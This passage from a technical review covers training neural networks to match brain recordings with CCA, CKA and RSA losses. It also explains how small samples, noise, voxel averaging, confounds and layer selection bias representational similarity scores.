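$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reach}} - \alpha\, \min(1, i/60)\, \bar\rho$$

where the first term is the reaching error and ρ̄ is the average of 12 canonical correlations, computed with a ridge term. The brain loss reaches full strength after 60 of the 700 steps. Each step uses all 28 training movements at 40 time points, or 1,120 rows, so the covariances don't come from small random batches. The brain data had only four independent directions, which limits ρ̄ to about one third.

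They chose α from 40 values using half of the 100 random starts and measured the error on the other half. This avoids the bias of choosing a setting and reporting its result on the same runs. The table shows how much lower the error was with real recordings, averaged over three monkeys and both types of network:

| Compared with | Trained targets | Held-out targets | New directions |
|---|---|---|---|
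| No CCA loss | 42.2% | 30.7% | 27.5% |
| Shuffled recordings | 51.1% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 41.8% | 34.6% | 28.9% |
| Recorded hand movements | 26.9% | 15.2% | 16.7% |

All the differences except the 15.2% were statistically significant. The tests cover variation between random starts, not between animals. Some of the new directions were only one degree away from a trained one.

The advantage of brain data over hand movements was less clear for robustness. When Kapitonova and Ball added noise to the sensory feedback of the recurrent networks, those trained with brain data had an average error of 26 to 31 millimetres, compared with 41 to 42 for those trained without the CCA loss. But for two of the three monkeys, networks trained with targets from hand movements were about as robust as those trained with brain data.

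They also measured tangling, which is not part of the loss. Tangling is low in motor cortex, meaning that similar patterns of activity tend to change in similar ways. This may help against noise, because a small disturbance then doesn't send the activity in a different direction. Training with brain data reduced the recurrent networks' tangling by 48% to 68%. All the substitute targets reduced it too, though usually by less, so low tangling alone doesn't show transfer from the brain.

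### Comparison with Deep CCA

The losses differ most in how much the parts outside the classifier can change. Deep CCA allows the most change, because it trains an encoder for each view. With similarity matrices and CKA, nearly all the adjustment happens in the classifier, but the researcher has to decide in advance how much weight to give each neuron. Response prediction treats every neuron as a separate target. Its loss is an average over images, so even small batches give an unbiased gradient. Similarity-matrix losses are averages over pairs of images, so their gradients are also unbiased unless a mean has to be estimated from the batch.

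| Loss | Changes to the network's activations that it ignores | Weights of neurons | Extra trainable parts | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CCA | Invertible linear maps, and others that the encoder can undo | Learned | Two encoder networks | Large, or with corrected estimates |
| Linear CCA | Invertible linear maps, apart from the ridge | Computed from the data | None | Large |
| Similarity matrices | Rotations, and the length of each image's activity vector | Set in advance | None, or one weight per layer | Pairs of images are enough |
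| CKA | Rotations and overall scaling | Set in advance, with more influence for high variance | None | Large |
| Predicted responses, trained readout | Invertible linear maps | Set in advance | A readout for each neuron | Any size |
| Predicted responses, frozen readout | Only changes that leave the predictions the same | Set in advance | None after the first fit | Any size |

Shuffled controls have given different results across experiments, but the loss may not be the main reason. The two experiments in which shuffled data did almost as well as real data both measured accuracy on clean images and used the same recordings from anaesthetized monkeys. The other experiments used recordings from awake animals or people and measured robustness, reaching error or the prediction of brain responses. Running Deep CCA on one of the newer datasets, with distorted test images, would help show whether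 the difference came from the loss, the recordings or the test.

| Loss and data | Measured result | Real compared with shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep CCA, monkey V1 | Accuracy on clean images | Almost equal |
| Similarity matrices, monkey V1 | Accuracy on clean images | Almost equal |
| Similarity matrices, mouse V1 | Accuracy on noisy images | Real much better, shuffled slightly better than no brain data |
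| Predicted responses, monkey V1 | Accuracy on distorted images | Real better, no benefit from shuffled |
| Predicted responses, six datasets | Prediction of brain responses | Real raised the score, shuffled lowered it |
| Linear CCA, monkey motor cortex | Reaching error | 51% lower with real data |

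## How small samples, noise and confounds distort the scores

Ordinary CKA can be close to 1 for two sets of random numbers when there are few images, and far below 1 for two samples from the same brain area when there are few recorded neurons. Noise and the choice of images distort both CKA and RSA further. These errors matter whether researchers use such a score as a training loss or to check whether training has made a network more brain-like.

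### Too few images

The diagonal of a kernel matrix contains each image's dot product with itself. These entries are large in every system, so they match even when the systems differ in which images they represent as similar.

Suppose a network and a brain area respond to images of a dog, a wolf, a teapot and a truck. In both systems, the response to each image has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the others, except that the dot product is 0.2 for the dog and the wolf in the network, and 0.2 for the dog and the teapot in the brain area. The CKA between the two systems is 0.98, even though the only pair of images with similar responses is different in each.

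The same happens with random numbers. If two views of *n* images contain independent, normally distributed entries in *P*₁ and *P*₂ columns, the diagonal entries of the kernel matrices are about *P*₁ and *P*₂, while the others scatter around zero. Only the diagonals contribute to the average overlap, which is *nP*₁*P*₂. The squared norm of each matrix is about *n*(*P*² + (*n* + 1)*P*), so

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{P_1}\right)\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{P_2}\right)}}$$

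For two unrelated views with the same number of columns, this gives:

| Images | 100 columns each | 1,000 columns each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If the 800 columns of monkey V1 data and the 4,096 activations of CORnet-Z's V1 block were all random numbers, their CKA would be 0.61 over all 956 images and 0.96 in a batch of 50. Real columns are correlated, so the score depends on their effective dimension instead of their number. If the effective dimension were 25 in both views, unrelated data would score 0.03 over all the images and 0.33 in a batch of 50.

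In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe compared two image classifiers with three people's fMRI responses to 720 images. Ordinary centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores were only slightly higher when the responses were paired with the correct images than when they were shuffled. With MEG recordings, there was no difference. The scores also rose from layer to layer even with shuffled responses, so without that control, the rise could be mistaken for evidence that later layers are more brain-like.

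The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. Debiased CKA sets the diagonal of each kernel matrix *K* to zero and then centres the other entries with slightly different divisors from the usual ones:

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_l K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_k K_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} K_{kl} \qquad (i \neq j)$$

The score is the cosine similarity of the two resulting matrices. It can be negative, and for unrelated data it averages about zero. In the example with four images, it is −0.5. With only three images, every entry of the centred matrix is zero, so the score is undefined.

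With this correction, Murphy and colleagues found no similarity for random or shuffled data. For correctly paired fMRI data, they recovered the familiar pattern in which early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later layers. But the scores were small, and they found no similarity for the MEG data.

They also note that the earlier studies using CKA to compare or align networks with brains don't specify the debiased version. This could affect training because, if the diagonal dominates the brain's kernel matrix, the CKA gradient strengthens the network's weak components and weakens its strong ones until all images are about equally dissimilar. Shuffled recordings would have the same effect, so an ordinary CKA loss could act as a regularizer unrelated to the brain.

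### Too few neurons

Debiased CKA corrects for the number of images but not for the number of neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that recording few neurons makes the score too low.

The error comes from CKA's denominator. When there are many images, each squared norm is proportional to the average squared covariance over all pairs of neurons in one system, including each neuron paired with itself. These self-pairs have high values because a neuron correlates perfectly with itself. They make up a negligible share of the pairs in a population of millions of neurons, but one in 50 pairs in a sample of 50. The numerator pairs neurons from different systems and has no self-pairs, so only the denominator is too large.

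If all neurons have the same variance, the debiased score is approximately the true CKA multiplied by one factor for each system,

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q}{Q + \gamma - 1}}$$

where *Q* is the number of recorded neurons in that system and γ is the effective dimension of its full population. Take two samples of 50 neurons from one area with an effective dimension of 100. The true CKA is 1, but the expected score is 0.34. With 1,000 neurons in each sample it is 0.91.

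Chun and colleagues leave out the self-pairs, just as debiased CKA leaves out each image's similarity to itself. With many images, their estimate of the squared norm is

$$\frac{1}{Q(Q-1)} \sum_{\alpha \neq \beta} c_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

where *c*αβ is the covariance of neurons α and β. The full estimator also corrects for the number of images. The resulting CKA still has a small bias because it is a ratio of estimates.

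The new CKA estimator was tested on the large macaque dataset, with each electrode treated as a neuron. When the electrodes in one brain area of one animal were split into two groups, the true CKA between the groups should have been 1 on average. The older estimators gave much lower values that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes.

Between the two monkeys, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. The best layers of ResNet-18 and CORnet-S also matched IT less well than they matched V1, but relative to the similarity between the monkeys, the networks did about equally well in all three areas. The older estimators could not show this reliably, because their scores for V4 and IT were still changing when all the electrodes were included.

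Chun and colleagues also correct Murphy and colleagues, noting that debiased CKA may still depend on the number of neurons even though it gives zero for random data however many there are. The true value for random data is zero, so multiplying it by a factor that depends on the number of neurons would still give zero.

When researchers compare several models with the same recording, the factor for the brain is the same for every model, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it distorts comparisons between brain areas or between recordings of different sizes.

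The correction assumes that the recorded neurons are a random sample of the population. An electrode array covers one small patch of cortex, so it may miss whole groups of neurons. Splitting the electrodes can't reveal this, because both halves come from the same patches. Some of the difference between the monkeys may therefore reflect where the surgeons placed the arrays.

### Voxels that average over neurons

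If an fMRI voxel averages 10,000 neurons, a change that they all share keeps its full size in the average. Changes that are unrelated from neuron to neuron mostly cancel, so they shrink to about 1% of their size. As a result, the measured distances between images depend far too much on overall activity.

Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte, in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, prove that if each voxel pools a random set of neurons, subtracting the mean over voxels from each image's response pattern restores the true relative distances on average. Correlation distance includes this subtraction, which may be why it has given similar results for human fMRI and for recordings of single neurons in monkeys.

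However, correlation distance also rescales every pattern to the same variance. If two images hardly activate an area, their patterns are mostly noise, so their correlation is low and they appear very different, even though the area barely distinguishes them. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte therefore suggest subtracting the mean and then using Euclidean distance.

Real voxels pool neighbouring neurons, not random ones. In V1, preferred orientation changes over a much smaller distance than preferred position in the visual field, so averaging removes more information about orientation than about position, and subtracting the mean can't restore it.

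### Noise that differs or is shared between trials

Noise in the recordings makes distances too large on average. Suppose a neuron's true response to two images differs by one spike, and noise adds or subtracts two spikes from the measured difference with equal probability. The measured difference is then 3 or −1, and its square averages 5 instead of 1. If all images are equally noisy, this adds about the same amount to every squared distance, which doesn't affect RSA with an ordinary correlation, but random scatter in the distances still lowers the score. If some images have noisier responses than others, the noisier images wrongly appear unlike everything else.

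Cross-validated distances remove this bias in the same way as the Eckhart–Young loss, by multiplying two independent estimates, here from separate sets of trials, A and B:

$$d_{ij} = (x_i^A - x_j^A) \cdot (x_i^B - x_j^B)$$

In the example, the four equally likely products are 9, −3, −3 and 1, which average to the correct value of 1. Unlike an ordinary squared distance, an individual estimate can be negative, and the errors could not cancel otherwise.

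The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how noisy the neurons are and how their noise correlates, so unreliable channels count less. *Predictive learning shapes the representational geometry of the human brain* uses it to track how MEG responses to tones changed as people learned a sequence. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, by van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, describes free software that includes improved distance estimates.

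Shared noise can raise a score instead. If two brain areas are recorded in the same trials, fluctuations that affect both make their representations look more alike than they are. Responses from the same scanning run also resemble each other because brain activity and the scanner signal change slowly. An artificial network has no such noise, but the order of the images can still raise its score. If all the animals appear in one run and all the vehicles in another, differences between the runs will add to the separation between animals and vehicles in the brain data, and any network that separates these categories will score higher. Mixing the categories within each run and comparing responses across runs both help.

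Noise ceilings correct for the noise that remains after averaging. If half the variance in the averaged responses comes from the images, a perfect model's predictions would correlate with those responses at √0.5, or about 0.71. A model with a correlation of 0.5 has therefore reached about 70% of the ceiling. Gokce and colleagues adjust their scores in this way before comparing datasets, and exclude people with very noisy EEG recordings.

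Another common ceiling is how well one person's brain data predicts another's. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that this can be misleading, because simple features tend to dominate representations. Two people's data may match well mainly because of those features, so a model could approach the ceiling without doing the harder computations that both brains perform.

### Images with correlated properties

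Light bulbs and glossy balloons are similar in shape and shininess, and dogs differ from them in both. On a set of such images, a system that represents only shape and one that represents only shininess produce nearly the same similarity matrix. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

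One demonstration of a confound used 3,200 images in eight categories and recordings from monkeys' IT. Each image had an added white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, whose position depended only on the category. Categories with similar IT responses had patches close together. A network trained on these images relied entirely on the patch, and its accuracy fell to about chance when the patch was missing. But with the patch present, its RSA score with IT matched that of a network trained normally on natural images. Scores were significantly lower when the patch positions were unrelated to the similarity of IT responses.

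They chose the positions using the monkeys' own data, which could be an objection to the result. In another experiment, with human fMRI data, they chose the single pixel's position for each category by hand, using only the hierarchy of the six categories. The pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces were close together. Averaged over five arrangements, networks that relied on this pixel again matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did.

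These confounds were artificial, and neither the monkeys nor the people saw the added pixels. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether confounds explain the scores in published studies. But real images also fall into a hierarchy of categories. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so a network that uses only texture could easily produce a brain-like similarity matrix.

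RSA's developers had already noted that two systems can have the same distances between stimuli but distribute the information differently over their neurons. They regard this as an advantage because a later brain area can read out the same information either way. Dujmović and colleagues agree, but object that RSA also ignores which properties of the images the neurons represent.

Kriegeskorte is also a co-author of Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, which replies to Bowers and colleagues' broader critique of neural networks as models of vision. Golan and colleagues argue that an ideal model should explain both behaviour and brain activity, with natural images as well as in designed experiments. Dujmović and colleagues similarly recommend testing models on more varied images and changing suspected confounds experimentally.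 The two sides disagree more about what existing networks have achieved than about how to test new ones.

### Removing the similarity of the inputs

Pixel similarity can also be a confound, because images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activity in early layers, even if the network's weights are random. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) added large amounts of random noise to the weights of two networks and compared their first layers. The CKA between them was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it.

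Their remedy is to subtract the part of each similarity matrix *K* that the input similarities *K*⁰ predict:

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

After correction with the least-squares coefficient α̂, the score was 0.43 for the two random networks and 0.72 for the two trained ones. This example used only 20 images, so the diagonal probably also contributed to the original scores.

Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. The table shows the results when they made the random networks by adding noise to trained weights:

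| Block | CKA | CKA, corrected | RSA | RSA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 to 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction helps a lot in early blocks but not in later ones. Networks trained on different tasks may have less in common in the later blocks, so failing to detect similarity there is not necessarily an error.

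For recordings from V1, subtracting pixel similarity may remove too much. In the mouse V1 data that Attias and colleagues studied, neural similarity and pixel similarity correlated at 0.83, so pixel similarity accounted for about 69% of the variance in neural similarity. Some of this shared variance is a confound, but some of it reflects what V1 neurons represent. Reporting scores both with and without the correction is more informative.

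### When similar systems look different

The choice of images can also hide similarities. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that respond to directions on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's response falls to zero for directions 90 degrees or more from its preferred one. The test stimuli are also 90 degrees apart.

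If the preferred directions coincide with the stimuli, each stimulus activates one neuron and the similarity between any two stimuli is 0. If the preferred directions all shift by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons equally and neighbouring stimuli have a similarity of 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases, but the ordinary CKA between the two codes is only 0.82. Shifting the stimuli by 45 degrees instead would swap the two similarity matrices. Testing with many directions would describe the codes more completely, but their similarity matrices would still differ.

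*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two trained networks computing the same difficult function, whether a sum was odd or even, looked less similar under RSA than either did to a network that computed only simple features. Simple features account for much of the variance and look alike in every network, whereas each network can represent the difficult function differently. A low RSA score therefore doesn't show that a network and a brain perform different computations.

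### Choosing a measure and a layer

Cloos and colleagues' software package collects about 100 similarity measures from 14 earlier packages. They note that the measures' names and implementations vary between studies, so two papers that report "RSA" may have used different distances, correlations and ways of averaging. Dujmović and colleagues cite a comparison of distance measures for fMRI in which the best measure varied between studies but was consistent across brain areas within a study.

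The choice of measure matters most when models have similar scores. Gokce and colleagues found that, with enough training, many different architectures reached about the same similarity to the brain. Their main result, that similarity levels off as pretraining grows, held for several measures. But when the leading models differ by only a few thousandths, changing the measure can easily reorder them.

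Selecting the best layer can also change a ranking. Researchers often score every layer of a network and report the highest value, which favours deeper networks because they have more chances of a high score. If all layers are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of five layers exceeds the true value by 0.012 on average and the best of 50 by 0.022. Errors in neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so the real advantage is smaller, but it could still matter when differences are as small as the 0.006 improvement from fine-tuning ViT-S on brain data.

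Gokce and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing one layer for each brain area through cross-validation on the training images. They use the same layer for every subject and compute the final score on images that weren't used to choose it.

The result also depends on which neurons or units are compared. According to *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), small and unrepresentative groups of neurons can produce a match between two systems. Repeating the comparison without the units that contribute most would show whether this has happened. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) raises the more basic objection that different measures identify different mechanisms, and the method does not determine which of them matters for recognizing objects.

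### Testing a network trained on brain data

Scoring a network on the same recordings used to train it is circular, so researchers usually test it on other images. In 2016, Cichy and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the 118 images in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* out of their network's training, even though they trained the network only on labels.

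The test images have to differ in content from the training images. Some of the 956 monkey stimuli show the same picture at different sizes or orientations, and a random split would put versions of one picture in both sets, so all versions of a picture should stay in the same set. New images from the same collection can also have the same confounds, so it is better to include images from another source or images that separate the suspected properties. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* recommends changing images in this way before using RSA to compare networks with brains.

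Testing on a new animal is a stricter check, because a network may have learned features specific to one animal's neurons or to a particular electrode array. Scores from this test should be compared with the similarity between the animals themselves. The corrected CKA between two monkeys' IT areas is only about 0.3, so a network trained on one monkey can't be expected to match the other closely.

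Testing a trained network with a different similarity measure can reveal shortcuts that raised its training score. For example, a network trained with CKA may have matched only the strongest component of the recordings, which Procrustes distance would show. After training with Deep CCA, a new linear mapping should replace the encoders, so that the score depends on the classifier's own activations. As a control, a network trained on shuffled recordings should go through the same tests.

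Behaviour provides evidence that doesn't depend on a choice of neurons or voxels. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* mentions several measures that compare decisions image by image, including Cohen's kappa. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a network and a person make errors on the same images. If each labels 80% of images correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the images. If they do so on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. A brain-data loss that makes a network's vision more like people's should raise kappa on new images. The monkeys in the Deep CCA experiment were anaesthetized and made no decisions, so the behavioural data would have to come from other animals or from people.
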